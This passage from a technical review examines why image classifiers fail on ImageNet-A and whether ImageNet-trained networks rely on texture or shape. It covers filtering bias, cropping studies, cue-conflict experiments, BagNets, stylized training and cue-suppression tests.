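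The models' general ability is the same in these cases. A score on a filtered set partly measures how similar a model's mistakes are to those of the filtering model, so a weaker model can rank above a better one. Suppose model C misclassifies 300 of the 1,000 photographs, independently of A. It scores 70% on the filtered set, well ahead of B if B shares 120 of A's mistakes, even though B classifies more of the full 1,000 correctly.

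The ranking of CLIP and AlexNet reverses on ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues built from images that a CLIP model got wrong in every crop they tried. That model classifies 75.03% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.16% for AlexNet, but on ImageNet-Hard it scores 1.86% and AlexNet scores 7.34%. A version of CLIP that takes larger images played no part in the filtering and still scores only 2.02%, so the filtering also lowers the scores of closely related models.

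Wrong labels contribute to this reversal, because the filter is more likely to keep mislabelled images and a weaker model sometimes predicts the wrong label by accident. Taesiri and colleagues removed more than 2,000 images with doubtful labels and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo reports that, in samples from the final set, two judges agreed that 17% of the images from ImageNet were mislabelled, as were 30.5% of those from sketches and several other sources.

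The same problem affects a dataset for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. For *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), Lau, Kim and colleagues ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 on a large photo collection, looked for confident mistakes, and kept 7,934 images after human checks. EfficientDet-D7's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and names objects, fell from 53.4 on standard photographs to 13.6 on these images, a drop of 74.5%. An older detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 21.2 to 13.5, a drop of 36.3%.

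Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones. Another possible explanation is the filtering, since they selected images on which EfficientDet-D7 made mistakes. But filtering can't fully explain the result, because RetinaNet's performance fell by 72% even though that detector wasn't used to select the images.

On ImageNet-A, too, networks that were not used in the filtering do badly. DenseNet-121 scores around 2% and AlexNet 1.77%, and even DeiT-base, which uses no convolutions, scores more than 60 points below the usual accuracy on ordinary photographs of these classes. The photographs are therefore hard for many kinds of network, but the filtering still distorts comparisons between them. DeiT-base may beat ResNet-152 partly because its mistakes differ from those of the ResNet-50 used in the filtering.

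### Background and object size

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) looked through the stingrays and red foxes and noticed that objects in ImageNet-A were often small and the backgrounds cluttered or unusual. ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. The researchers drew heatmaps for 100 randomly chosen photographs. A ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, classified only six of them correctly, and for about 70% of its mistakes, the regions supporting the wrong class didn't overlap the object at all.

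To test whether backgrounds cause the mistakes, the researchers cropped the photographs to the labelled object. Ten volunteers each took 20 classes and drew a rectangle around the object in every photograph. The researchers discarded 127 photographs that showed objects of several classes or in which the volunteers couldn't recognise the object even when they knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. The networks then classified the remaining 7,373 cropped objects without further training. The last column below shows the net fall in errors as a share of the errors on whole photographs.

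| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped object | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 38.03% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% | 27% |

Cropping helped every network. For ResNet-50, part of the improvement could be luck, because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that this network misclassified, and almost any change to them will correct some of its errors. The effect of luck appears to be small. A newly trained ResNet-50 classifies only 2.17% of the photographs correctly, and Taesiri and colleagues measured 2.11% accuracy when they averaged an older ResNet-50's predictions over nine crops without enlarging the picture.

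Cropping removes background but also enlarges the object, because the crop is resized to the network's fixed input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 smaller crops that kept the object at roughly its original size. For example, if an object had filled about half the width of the original picture, they resized the crop to 112 by 112 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Accuracy on these smaller crops was 16.94%. They attribute the rise from 0% to 16.94% mainly to removing the background, and the further rise to 25.17% mainly to enlarging the object.

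The split is approximate. In 986 of the photographs, the object's longer side is less than an eighth of the picture's, so the network received a crop of at most 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than anything it had trained on. It may have failed on many of these only because the crops were so small. If so, removing the background accounts for more than 17 points. For the 868 photographs in the larger of the two size groups involved, doubling the crop size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

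A program can do some of this cropping itself. Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes and then classifies their contents, on ImageNet photographs with known object positions. Using ResNet-50 as the classifier, it reached 10.23% accuracy, compared with 3.91% for a plain ResNet-50 on images of the same size. With ResNeXt-101, accuracy rose from 7.43% to 22.31%.

### Zooming in without knowing where the object is

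Taesiri and colleagues studied framing more systematically, though their method doesn't separate object size from background. They resized each picture to 36 different scales and took a crop at nine positions for each, which gave 324 versions. They counted a picture as solvable if the network classified at least one version correctly. By this measure, 66.68% of ImageNet-A is solvable for ResNet-50.

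That number is less impressive than it sounds because guessing would also score well. With 200 classes and 324 attempts, a program that tried every class would always find the right one, and even independent random guesses would succeed on about 80% of the pictures. ResNet-50 does worse than this because its predictions for neighbouring crops are similar, so it has far fewer than 324 independent attempts. The result for the 36 most useful crops is more informative, at 55.68% compared with 18% for trying 36 different classes. But Taesiri and colleagues used the correct labels to choose those crops, so this figure still overstates what zooming could achieve in practice.

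A fairer test uses a rule that needs no labels. Each network classified a range of zoomed-in crops, chosen because they were useful on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its prediction was the class with the highest confidence in any crop. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.21% to 16.11% for ResNet-50 and from 9.64% to 24.69% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The same rule lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 2.5 points, so it isn't a generally better way to classify.

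This gain of about 15 points is larger than any gain from data augmentation for ResNet-50 in the first experiments. Some methods may therefore do well on ImageNet-A because they handle small objects better. Res2Net blocks are one candidate because they are designed to process several scales, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

Taesiri and colleagues also ran an object detector with a vocabulary of 1,203 object names over both image sets, comparing only shared classes. ImageNet-A photographs contained more objects on average. This matters for interpreting the cropping results, because an extra object is different from a spurious cue. If a photograph labelled "lynx" also shows a chair and the network names the chair, it has recognised something that is really there. That is an error in a test with one label per picture, but a different kind of error from inferring a cow from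 grass.

### How much is left for spurious cues?

Wrong labels explain only a little of the 98% error rate on ImageNet-A. Guo reports that, in a sample of 600 ImageNet-A photographs, both judges called 4.0% mislabelled (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 5.5%), and at least one judge called 15.8% mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues' minimum estimate is about 6%.

The cropping experiment gives a rough idea of how much backgrounds and small objects matter together. Cropping eliminated between 18% and 31% of each network's errors, so most errors remained when the object filled the picture. Spurious backgrounds can account for only part of this reduction, since cropping also removes distracting objects and enlarges small target objects. However, the net reduction could understate how often the background had misled the network, because some photographs lose helpful context when cropped, and a network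 that is no longer misled may still fail because of an odd pose.

That second possibility may reconcile the cropping results with the heatmaps, in which about 70% of the mistakes seemed to depend on regions outside the object. Something about the object may prevent the network from classifying it correctly, while the background often determines which wrong label it gives.

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus to try to isolate the difficulty of the objects themselves. They discarded photographs in which the object's share of the picture was less than an eighth of the average for its class, then those in which ResNet-50 could recognise the cropped object. They trimmed background from the remaining 3,286 until the object's share matched the class average in ImageNet, which is about 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, scored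 49.57% on the trimmed photographs and 35.48% on the untrimmed versions.

Four adults studied 600 training photographs and then took a qualifying test on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two failed by scoring below 90%. The other two classified 600 photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus and scored 79.5% and 76.7%. They both misclassified only 47 of the photographs, about 8%, so at least one of them recognised each of the rest. The networks also did worse on photographs that the people found harder.

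People were therefore still about 28 points ahead of the best network after most of the excess background was removed. Li and colleagues attributed the gap to occlusion, image corruption and unusual viewing angles. Their examples also include a monarch butterfly that ResNet-50 classified as an apron, perhaps because of the gauze above it, and a red fox that it classified as a flamingo, perhaps because of the fox's unusual shape. Because they had filtered the set with ResNet-50 a second time, it again overrepresents images that are difficult for that network. The human score is also imprecise because it comes from only two people.

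Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, came closest to counting the causes of mistakes directly. Their program sorted the mistakes of 962 models by type. It attributed a mistake to a spurious correlation if the predicted class and the true class often appear together in ImageNet photographs, as skis and ski masks do, and are not too similar to each other. On ImageNet-A, spurious correlations accounted for at most 6.2% of the mistakes on artefacts, compared with up to 15% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Confusions between similar classes made up as much as 47% of the mistakes on living things, even though ImageNet-A was meant to avoid such classes.

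The true share of mistakes due to spurious cues could be higher than 6.2%. The program can detect a misleading object only if that object has its own ImageNet class, so it cannot connect "nail" with the wood behind it. It also does not count cases in which the usual background is missing, such as a stingray on the shore. Peychev and colleagues compared the program with a panel of experts on one model's ordinary ImageNet mistakes. The experts attributed 52 mistakes to spurious correlations and the program attributed 31, but only 7 mistakes were in both groups. On ImageNet-A, the program left at least half of the mistakes unexplained even for the best models, and many of these could involve texture or background.

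None of these studies measured how many ImageNet-A mistakes come from texture inside the object's outline. Lau and colleagues ran similar tests on object detectors, using their own filtered photographs. Replacing the background changed a detector's confidence very little, possibly because detectors learn from boxes drawn around objects. They then swapped random patches inside each box three times, which left the object's overall shape barely recognisable. EfficientDet-D7's confidence fell only modestly, and it still called a shark an airplane. Lau and colleagues interpret this as reliance on local texture and small parts of objects, but the test can't separate the two, because a patch that contains a whole fin keeps the fin's shape wherever it is moved.

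## Experiments that set shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues avoided the unfamiliar look of silhouettes and edge drawings by using images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. When shown a cat with elephant skin, a classifier answers "cat" if it relies on shape and "elephant" if it relies on texture. This experiment is the main evidence for the claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture, and most later studies of the bias use its images.

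### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos et al. started with the 160 objects on white backgrounds from their silhouette experiment and added 48 pictures of textures, three for each of the 16 categories. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of fur or skin. For objects like bottles, they used photographs of many of them side by side. The four CNNs classified every object and every texture correctly on its own.

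Style transfer then combined an object, such as a cat, with a texture, such as elephant skin. It adjusts an image's pixels step by step so that a CNN's filter responses at each position move closer to those for the cat, which preserves the layout. It also brings the correlations between different filters, averaged over the whole image, closer to those for the elephant skin. Because this average ignores position, it captures which patterns occur but not where they are.

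Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so only the other 1,200 count towards the result.

Ten people classified the images in a darkened lab. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds (200 according to the paper's appendix), followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise limits further visual processing, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process a picture in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, one for each category. They were told to choose the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the 1,000 ImageNet classes were mapped to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

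The measure that came out of this experiment is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for an image of a cat with elephant skin, followed by "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". A much deeper network, a very compact one and one trained on Open Images, a different photo collection, were also biased towards texture.

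People may have understood "object" to mean shape, so Geirhos and colleagues asked ten other people to ignore the shape and click on the texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, put this group's shape bias at about 70%. People evidently find it hard to ignore shape even when they try, so the wording of the task can't explain most of the difference between people and the networks.

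The size of the networks' texture bias is less certain. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut the silhouette of one object out of the texture of another, and the networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports a shape bias in every tested model when the texture does not fill the background.

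### What the shape-bias percentage leaves out

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there are many of these. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on the 1,200 images. It gave the shape answer on 11.7% of them (about 140) and the texture answer on 48.4% (about 581), so its shape bias was 140 / 721, or about 19%. On the remaining 479 images, 40% of the set, its answer matched neither. The human shape bias of 95.9% isn't an accuracy either, because people also found a substantial share of the images hard to recognise.

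A network's shape bias can therefore rise without the network recognising more shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a photograph had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), then retrained only its final layers to name ImageNet classes. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on the classes from the start. But the two networks chose the category matching the shape about equally often, for 14.2% and 13.5% of the images. The rotation-trained network chose the category matching the texture for 29.8% of the images, compared with 48.2% for the other network, and most of the difference went to categories that matched neither.

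*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reported that a vision transformer had a higher shape bias than a ResNet, although the ResNet's overall pattern of errors was closer to people's. These results are compatible because the shape-bias calculation discards most kinds of error.

Shape bias measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but the network may detect both. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture category of an image from the internal responses of trained networks. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier got 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures right. For ResNet-50, it got 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures right. Both networks therefore contain a lot of shape information that their final answers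 don't reflect, and some of it is lost in the last layers.

CNNs can also learn to use shape when the task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on figures in which many small copies of one letter form a large copy of another. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This suggests that the design of CNNs is unlikely to be the main cause of texture bias, and that the training photographs are a more likely one.

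### BagNets and the evidence in small patches

A network may not need global shape to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNets, networks that can't relate distant parts of a picture. They modified ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. Each response in the last layer then depends on a single patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A BagNet computes a score for every class from each patch, averages the scores over all patches and predicts the class with the highest average, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result.

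Geirhos and colleagues list top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose labelled class is among the model's five highest-scored classes. BagNets reached 70.0% with 9-pixel patches, 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. (Brendel and Bethge give 87.6% for 33-pixel patches.) A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the picture, and even 17-pixel patches were enough to match AlexNet.

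This shows that local evidence is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but not that texture is enough, since a small patch can also contain local shape. Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches that gave the most evidence for each class. For flamingos, these patches showed beaks, which are local shapes. For the tench, a large fish, they showed human fingers against a greenish background. The fingers are a spurious cue, present because anglers often hold up their catch for photos.

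BagNets don't show that ordinary networks use only local evidence. ResNet-50's top-5 error rate is 7.1%, about half the 13.6% of the 33-pixel BagNet, possibly because it uses larger structures. Brendel and Bethge tested for this by covering several separated patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering them together equals the sum of the separate effects if the patches are far enough apart. If a network needs two wheels in the right positions to recognise a bicycle, the effects generally won't add up this way.

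For VGG-16, the effects nearly added up when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more. In a second test, Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to the 33-pixel BagNet, about 13% of the picture. The average probability of the leading class was then 0.19 for VGG-16, 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for ResNet-152. VGG-16 therefore works a lot like a BagNet, but the resemblance is weaker for ResNets, including ResNet-50, the standard example of a texture-biased network.

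### Stylized training and Shape-ResNet

If networks use local evidence because it is enough to classify images, they should learn to use other evidence when it no longer is. For stylized training, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434, so that local patterns no longer helped to predict the class. They had made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so that a network couldn't do well on that test just by getting used to one method's quirks.

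BagNets provided a check that this worked. When trained and tested on stylized pictures, the 9-pixel version reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Stylized training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change to its architecture. The network still reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, although it had started from weights learned on photographs.

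The network trained only on stylized images had much lower top-1 accuracy on photographs than the standard network, so Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on stylized images and photographs together. They then trained it further on photographs alone and called the result Shape-ResNet. The table compares four ResNet-50s. Corruption error is an average over 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, fog and compression. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100. Detection is the score, from 0 to 100, of an object detector built on the network.

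| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Corruption error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized pictures | 60.18% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs (Shape-ResNet) | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Shape-ResNet does better than the standard network in every column, but by only 0.6 points in accuracy. It also trained for much longer, with 45 passes through the combined collection and another 60 through the photographs on top of standard training. A standard network with the same extra training would be a fairer comparison.

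Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to shape, because noise and bad weather disturb textures more than outlines. The results only partly fit this explanation. The network trained only on stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its corruption error was slightly higher than the standard network's. It performed better on noise and low contrast but not on blur, even though blur removes fine texture and largely preserves outlines. Its corruption error on out-of-focus pictures was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain many sharp edges and that the network came to rely on them. The network trained on both stylized and ordinary pictures had the lowest corruption error, which suggests that variety in the training images may matter as much as shape.

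### Augmentation, objectives and the cost of favouring shape

Changing how training photographs are cropped can increase a network's shape bias, even without training on paintings. Standard ImageNet training uses a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. Hermann and colleagues suspected that such crops cut off outlines and leave texture intact. When they used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its top-1 accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

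They then returned to random crops and added simple distortions to half of the training images. Each row in this table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
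| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions on three quarters of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Here the higher shape bias reflects more shape answers, unlike in the rotation experiment. The network in the last row recognised more than three times as many shapes as the one in the first row, but it still got the shape wrong on most images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 22.4% to 28.1% with colour distortion alone, then only to 30.5% as shape bias more than doubled.

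Training objectives had a smaller effect. SimCLR trains a network without class labels by teaching it to match differently distorted versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary network. But ordinary training with labels and the same distortions gave 40.4%, so the distortions explain the increase better than the objective does.

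In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) added a loss term that rewards an image network when the similarities between its internal representations match those between written descriptions of the classes. This shifted small networks towards shape on a cue-conflict set that the researchers built. Gains on the other test sets were modest, for example from 10.59% to 14.95% on ImageNet-R.

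Favouring shape can reduce accuracy when texture is informative. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters sample more widely spaced pixels, a change that earlier work had linked to shape bias. Only the final layer was retrained for each task. The modified network was 3.1 points more accurate on sketches, but its accuracy on photographs of dog breeds was 45.0%, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary network.

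Sawada and colleagues attribute this to the modified network using less texture. Their result on a collection of textures makes that doubtful, because the modified network scored 46.8% and the ordinary one 46.6%. If the modified network had lost its ability to use texture, it should have done worse. Its widely spaced filters may instead miss small details that are important for telling breeds apart, such as the shape of a muzzle.

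### Wider filters and larger models

Vision transformers let distant patches exchange information directly, so one might expect them to rely more on global shape. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models and found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs, though no model's shape bias matched that of people.

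Shape bias may depend on the distance over which a layer combines information, rather than on the transformer design as such. When Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over a small neighbourhood, shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) describes a CNN with filters up to 31 positions wide that had a higher shape bias than Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. A version of the same CNN with filters only 3 positions wide had about the same shape bias as ResNet-152. The comparison between the large-filter and small-filter versions is stronger evidence than the comparisons between unrelated models, because the two versions share a design.

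The 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues also included five ResNet-50s with different strengths of adversarial training. Shape bias rose with each increase in training strength. But the same networks became more vulnerable to random image damage, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees reduced their accuracy by about 50%. A strong preference for shape therefore doesn't guarantee general robustness.

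ViT-22B is a much larger vision transformer, with 22 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has a shape bias of 87%, close to the human 96%. Most models are between 20% and 30%. It is hard to say how much of the high shape bias is due to size, because the model also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

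### Prompts to vision-language models

A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Most models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, was an outlier at 47.9%, and it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. The CLIP image network that many of these models contain has a shape bias of about 60% by itself.

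They then changed the question to "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". Asking for the shape made little difference, but asking for the texture often lowered shape bias noticeably. They also had a language model write prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. The prompts that lowered and raised shape bias the most brought it to 49% and 72%. The share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture stayed about the same, so the prompts mostly turned shape answers into texture answers or the reverse.

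These prompts came from a search on the test images themselves, so the range would probably be narrower on new images. Even so, changing the prompt can give a network quite different shape biases without changing its weights. For a model that takes instructions, a single percentage therefore describes the model and the prompt together. People's percentages also depend on the instructions, since their answers shifted when they were told to go by texture.

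### Training that imitates infant vision

Training that starts with poor images has brought shape bias up to about the human level. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues knew of only one kind of model that had reached it, classifiers built from image-generating models. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast pictures with little colour, and their vision improves over many years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and applied them to training images. In one version, each pass through the training set corresponds to two months of life. For each image, their program does the following:

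1. It blurs the image to match visual acuity at that age.
2. It splits the image into coarse and fine wave patterns and deletes those too weak for someone of that age to see.
3. It mixes the colour image with a grey version, with more colour at later ages.

Lu and colleagues tested the networks on clear images after training. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One developmental schedule gave a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%, so favouring shape did not reduce accuracy in this case. A stronger schedule gave a shape bias of 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The strongest schedule gave 90%, and 94% with a smaller training set, which is about human level.

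Shape bias was 73% with only the contrast limits and 41% with only the blur. Lu and colleagues say the weak patterns that the contrast step deletes carry much of the texture. This step may therefore work for the same reason as stylized training. Shuffling the order of the ages led to a lower shape bias, even though the network saw the same kinds of degraded image.

IllusionBench tests shape recognition without style transfer. Its images show scenes whose elements are arranged to form a hidden shape, such as buildings that together make the outline of an animal. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images, one with stylized training in 14.3%, and one with the strongest developmental schedule in 36.2%. Networks with stylized training score very high on cue-conflict images but low here, so they may have learned to ignore painted surfaces without learning much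 about how the parts of a picture form a whole.

General-purpose models also did poorly on IllusionBench, even when prompted to look for the shape. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the shape in 21.2% of the images, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that cue-conflict tests show no clear preference for shape across OpenCLIP, a family of openly available models trained in the same way as CLIP. The paper treats this as a failure of the test, because other work suggests that training on images paired with text encourages the use of shape. It proposes a revised benchmark that measures sensitivity to each cue separately. But the models may have no strong preference. A cue-conflict test can't settle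 this, because a network that uses both cues equally well can have the same shape bias as one that uses both equally badly.

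## Experiments that remove or isolate one cue

In a cue-conflict image, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the object's outline takes up only part of it. A network might give the texture answer more often simply because the image contains more texture. Some researchers have edited the images to correct this imbalance. Others avoid the conflict between cues by removing one cue from ordinary photographs or showing each cue alone.

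### Faults in the cue-conflict images

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, edited the images and left the network unchanged. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% on the originals and 66.3% after they made the background white, so that the texture covered only the object. With either background, the network's answer matched the shape or the texture on about two thirds of the images, so the share of all images it classified by shape rose from 14% to 44%. When they faded the original background back in, texture bias rose linearly with the background's strength. Halving the width and height of the masked objects, which leaves a quarter of the textured area but half the outline length, raised shape bias further, to 87.7%.

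They explain these results by the number of pixels that carry each cue. To test this, they trained small CNNs on simple drawn images in which each class was a pair of features, such as a plus sign and a blue disc, and then combined features from different classes. The networks tended to classify the combined images by the feature with more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour, and swapping the sizes reversed the preferences. This shows that a conflict test with cues of unequal size can create a preference by itself. It doesn't show that ImageNet networks treat all cues alike, because these networks were not trained on photographs.

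The background effect extends beyond ResNet-50. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) masked the background for 86 models and found that shape bias increased consistently and substantially, by about as much as it does with stylized training.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* used a test from child psychology that needs no class names. Each trial has three images: an anchor, such as a cat with elephant skin, one with the same shape but a different texture, and one with the same texture but a different shape. The network is counted as choosing shape if its representation of the anchor is closer to that of the shape match than to that of the texture match. No trials are discarded. When the texture filled the background, ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of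 trials. On a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, while vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials.

Some of that shape preference could come from overlapping pixels, because the matching shapes were in the same position. Even an untrained ResNet-50 strongly favoured shape. When the experimenters moved the objects to random positions, all the models still favoured shape, but the preference was weaker for unfamiliar shapes filled with unfamiliar textures, and some models favoured texture when those shapes were large. With these unfamiliar shapes in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time. The networks trained on ImageNet chose it more often, so training on photographs had made them more sensitive to shape.

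The networks in Geirhos and colleagues' silhouette control still favoured texture, but a silhouette filled with texture lacks the contours inside the object, such as the eyes and the line of a leg. The later experiments masked the style-transfer images, which keep those contours. The difference in results could be a sign that networks use local shape.

The texture cue can also contain shape information. Burgert and colleagues point to a boat whose "chair texture" contains recognisable contours of chairs. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that, across classes, models' accuracy on the texture cues correlated with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Some answers counted as texture may therefore be responses to local shape.

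The human side of the comparison has problems too. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. Neither paper that raises this objection measured how large the effect was. When *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* asked people to name both cues in each image, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore be partly due to people not recognising the textures.

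### Preference and reliance

Even with perfect images, shape bias would not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A model that gets 80% and 20% right has the same shape bias, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* points out. Both rates can be low in practice. CNNs choosing freely among all 1,000 ImageNet classes named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

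Preference for a cue also differs from reliance on it, which is how much accuracy a network loses when the cue is removed. Suppose a network gives three points to the class that matches an object's texture and two to the class that matches its outline, then picks the class with the most points. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" by three points to two, and because texture always wins such conflicts, its shape bias is 0%. Yet it doesn't need texture to recognize an elephant in an ordinary photograph, because with the skin's texture removed, the outline still gives "elephant" two points and no other class has any.

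ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R come closer to testing reliance. A pencil drawing of an elephant lacks the elephant's texture, but it doesn't usually have a cat's fur in its place.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue in ordinary photographs. They took 50 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad categories and made four altered versions of each:

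- For global shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares.
- For local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but tries to preserve strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the pictures. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and each person saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a list of category names, with no icons, or answered "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability above 50%. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

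| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
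| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The six-by-six grid was the most damaging for every network and for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training.

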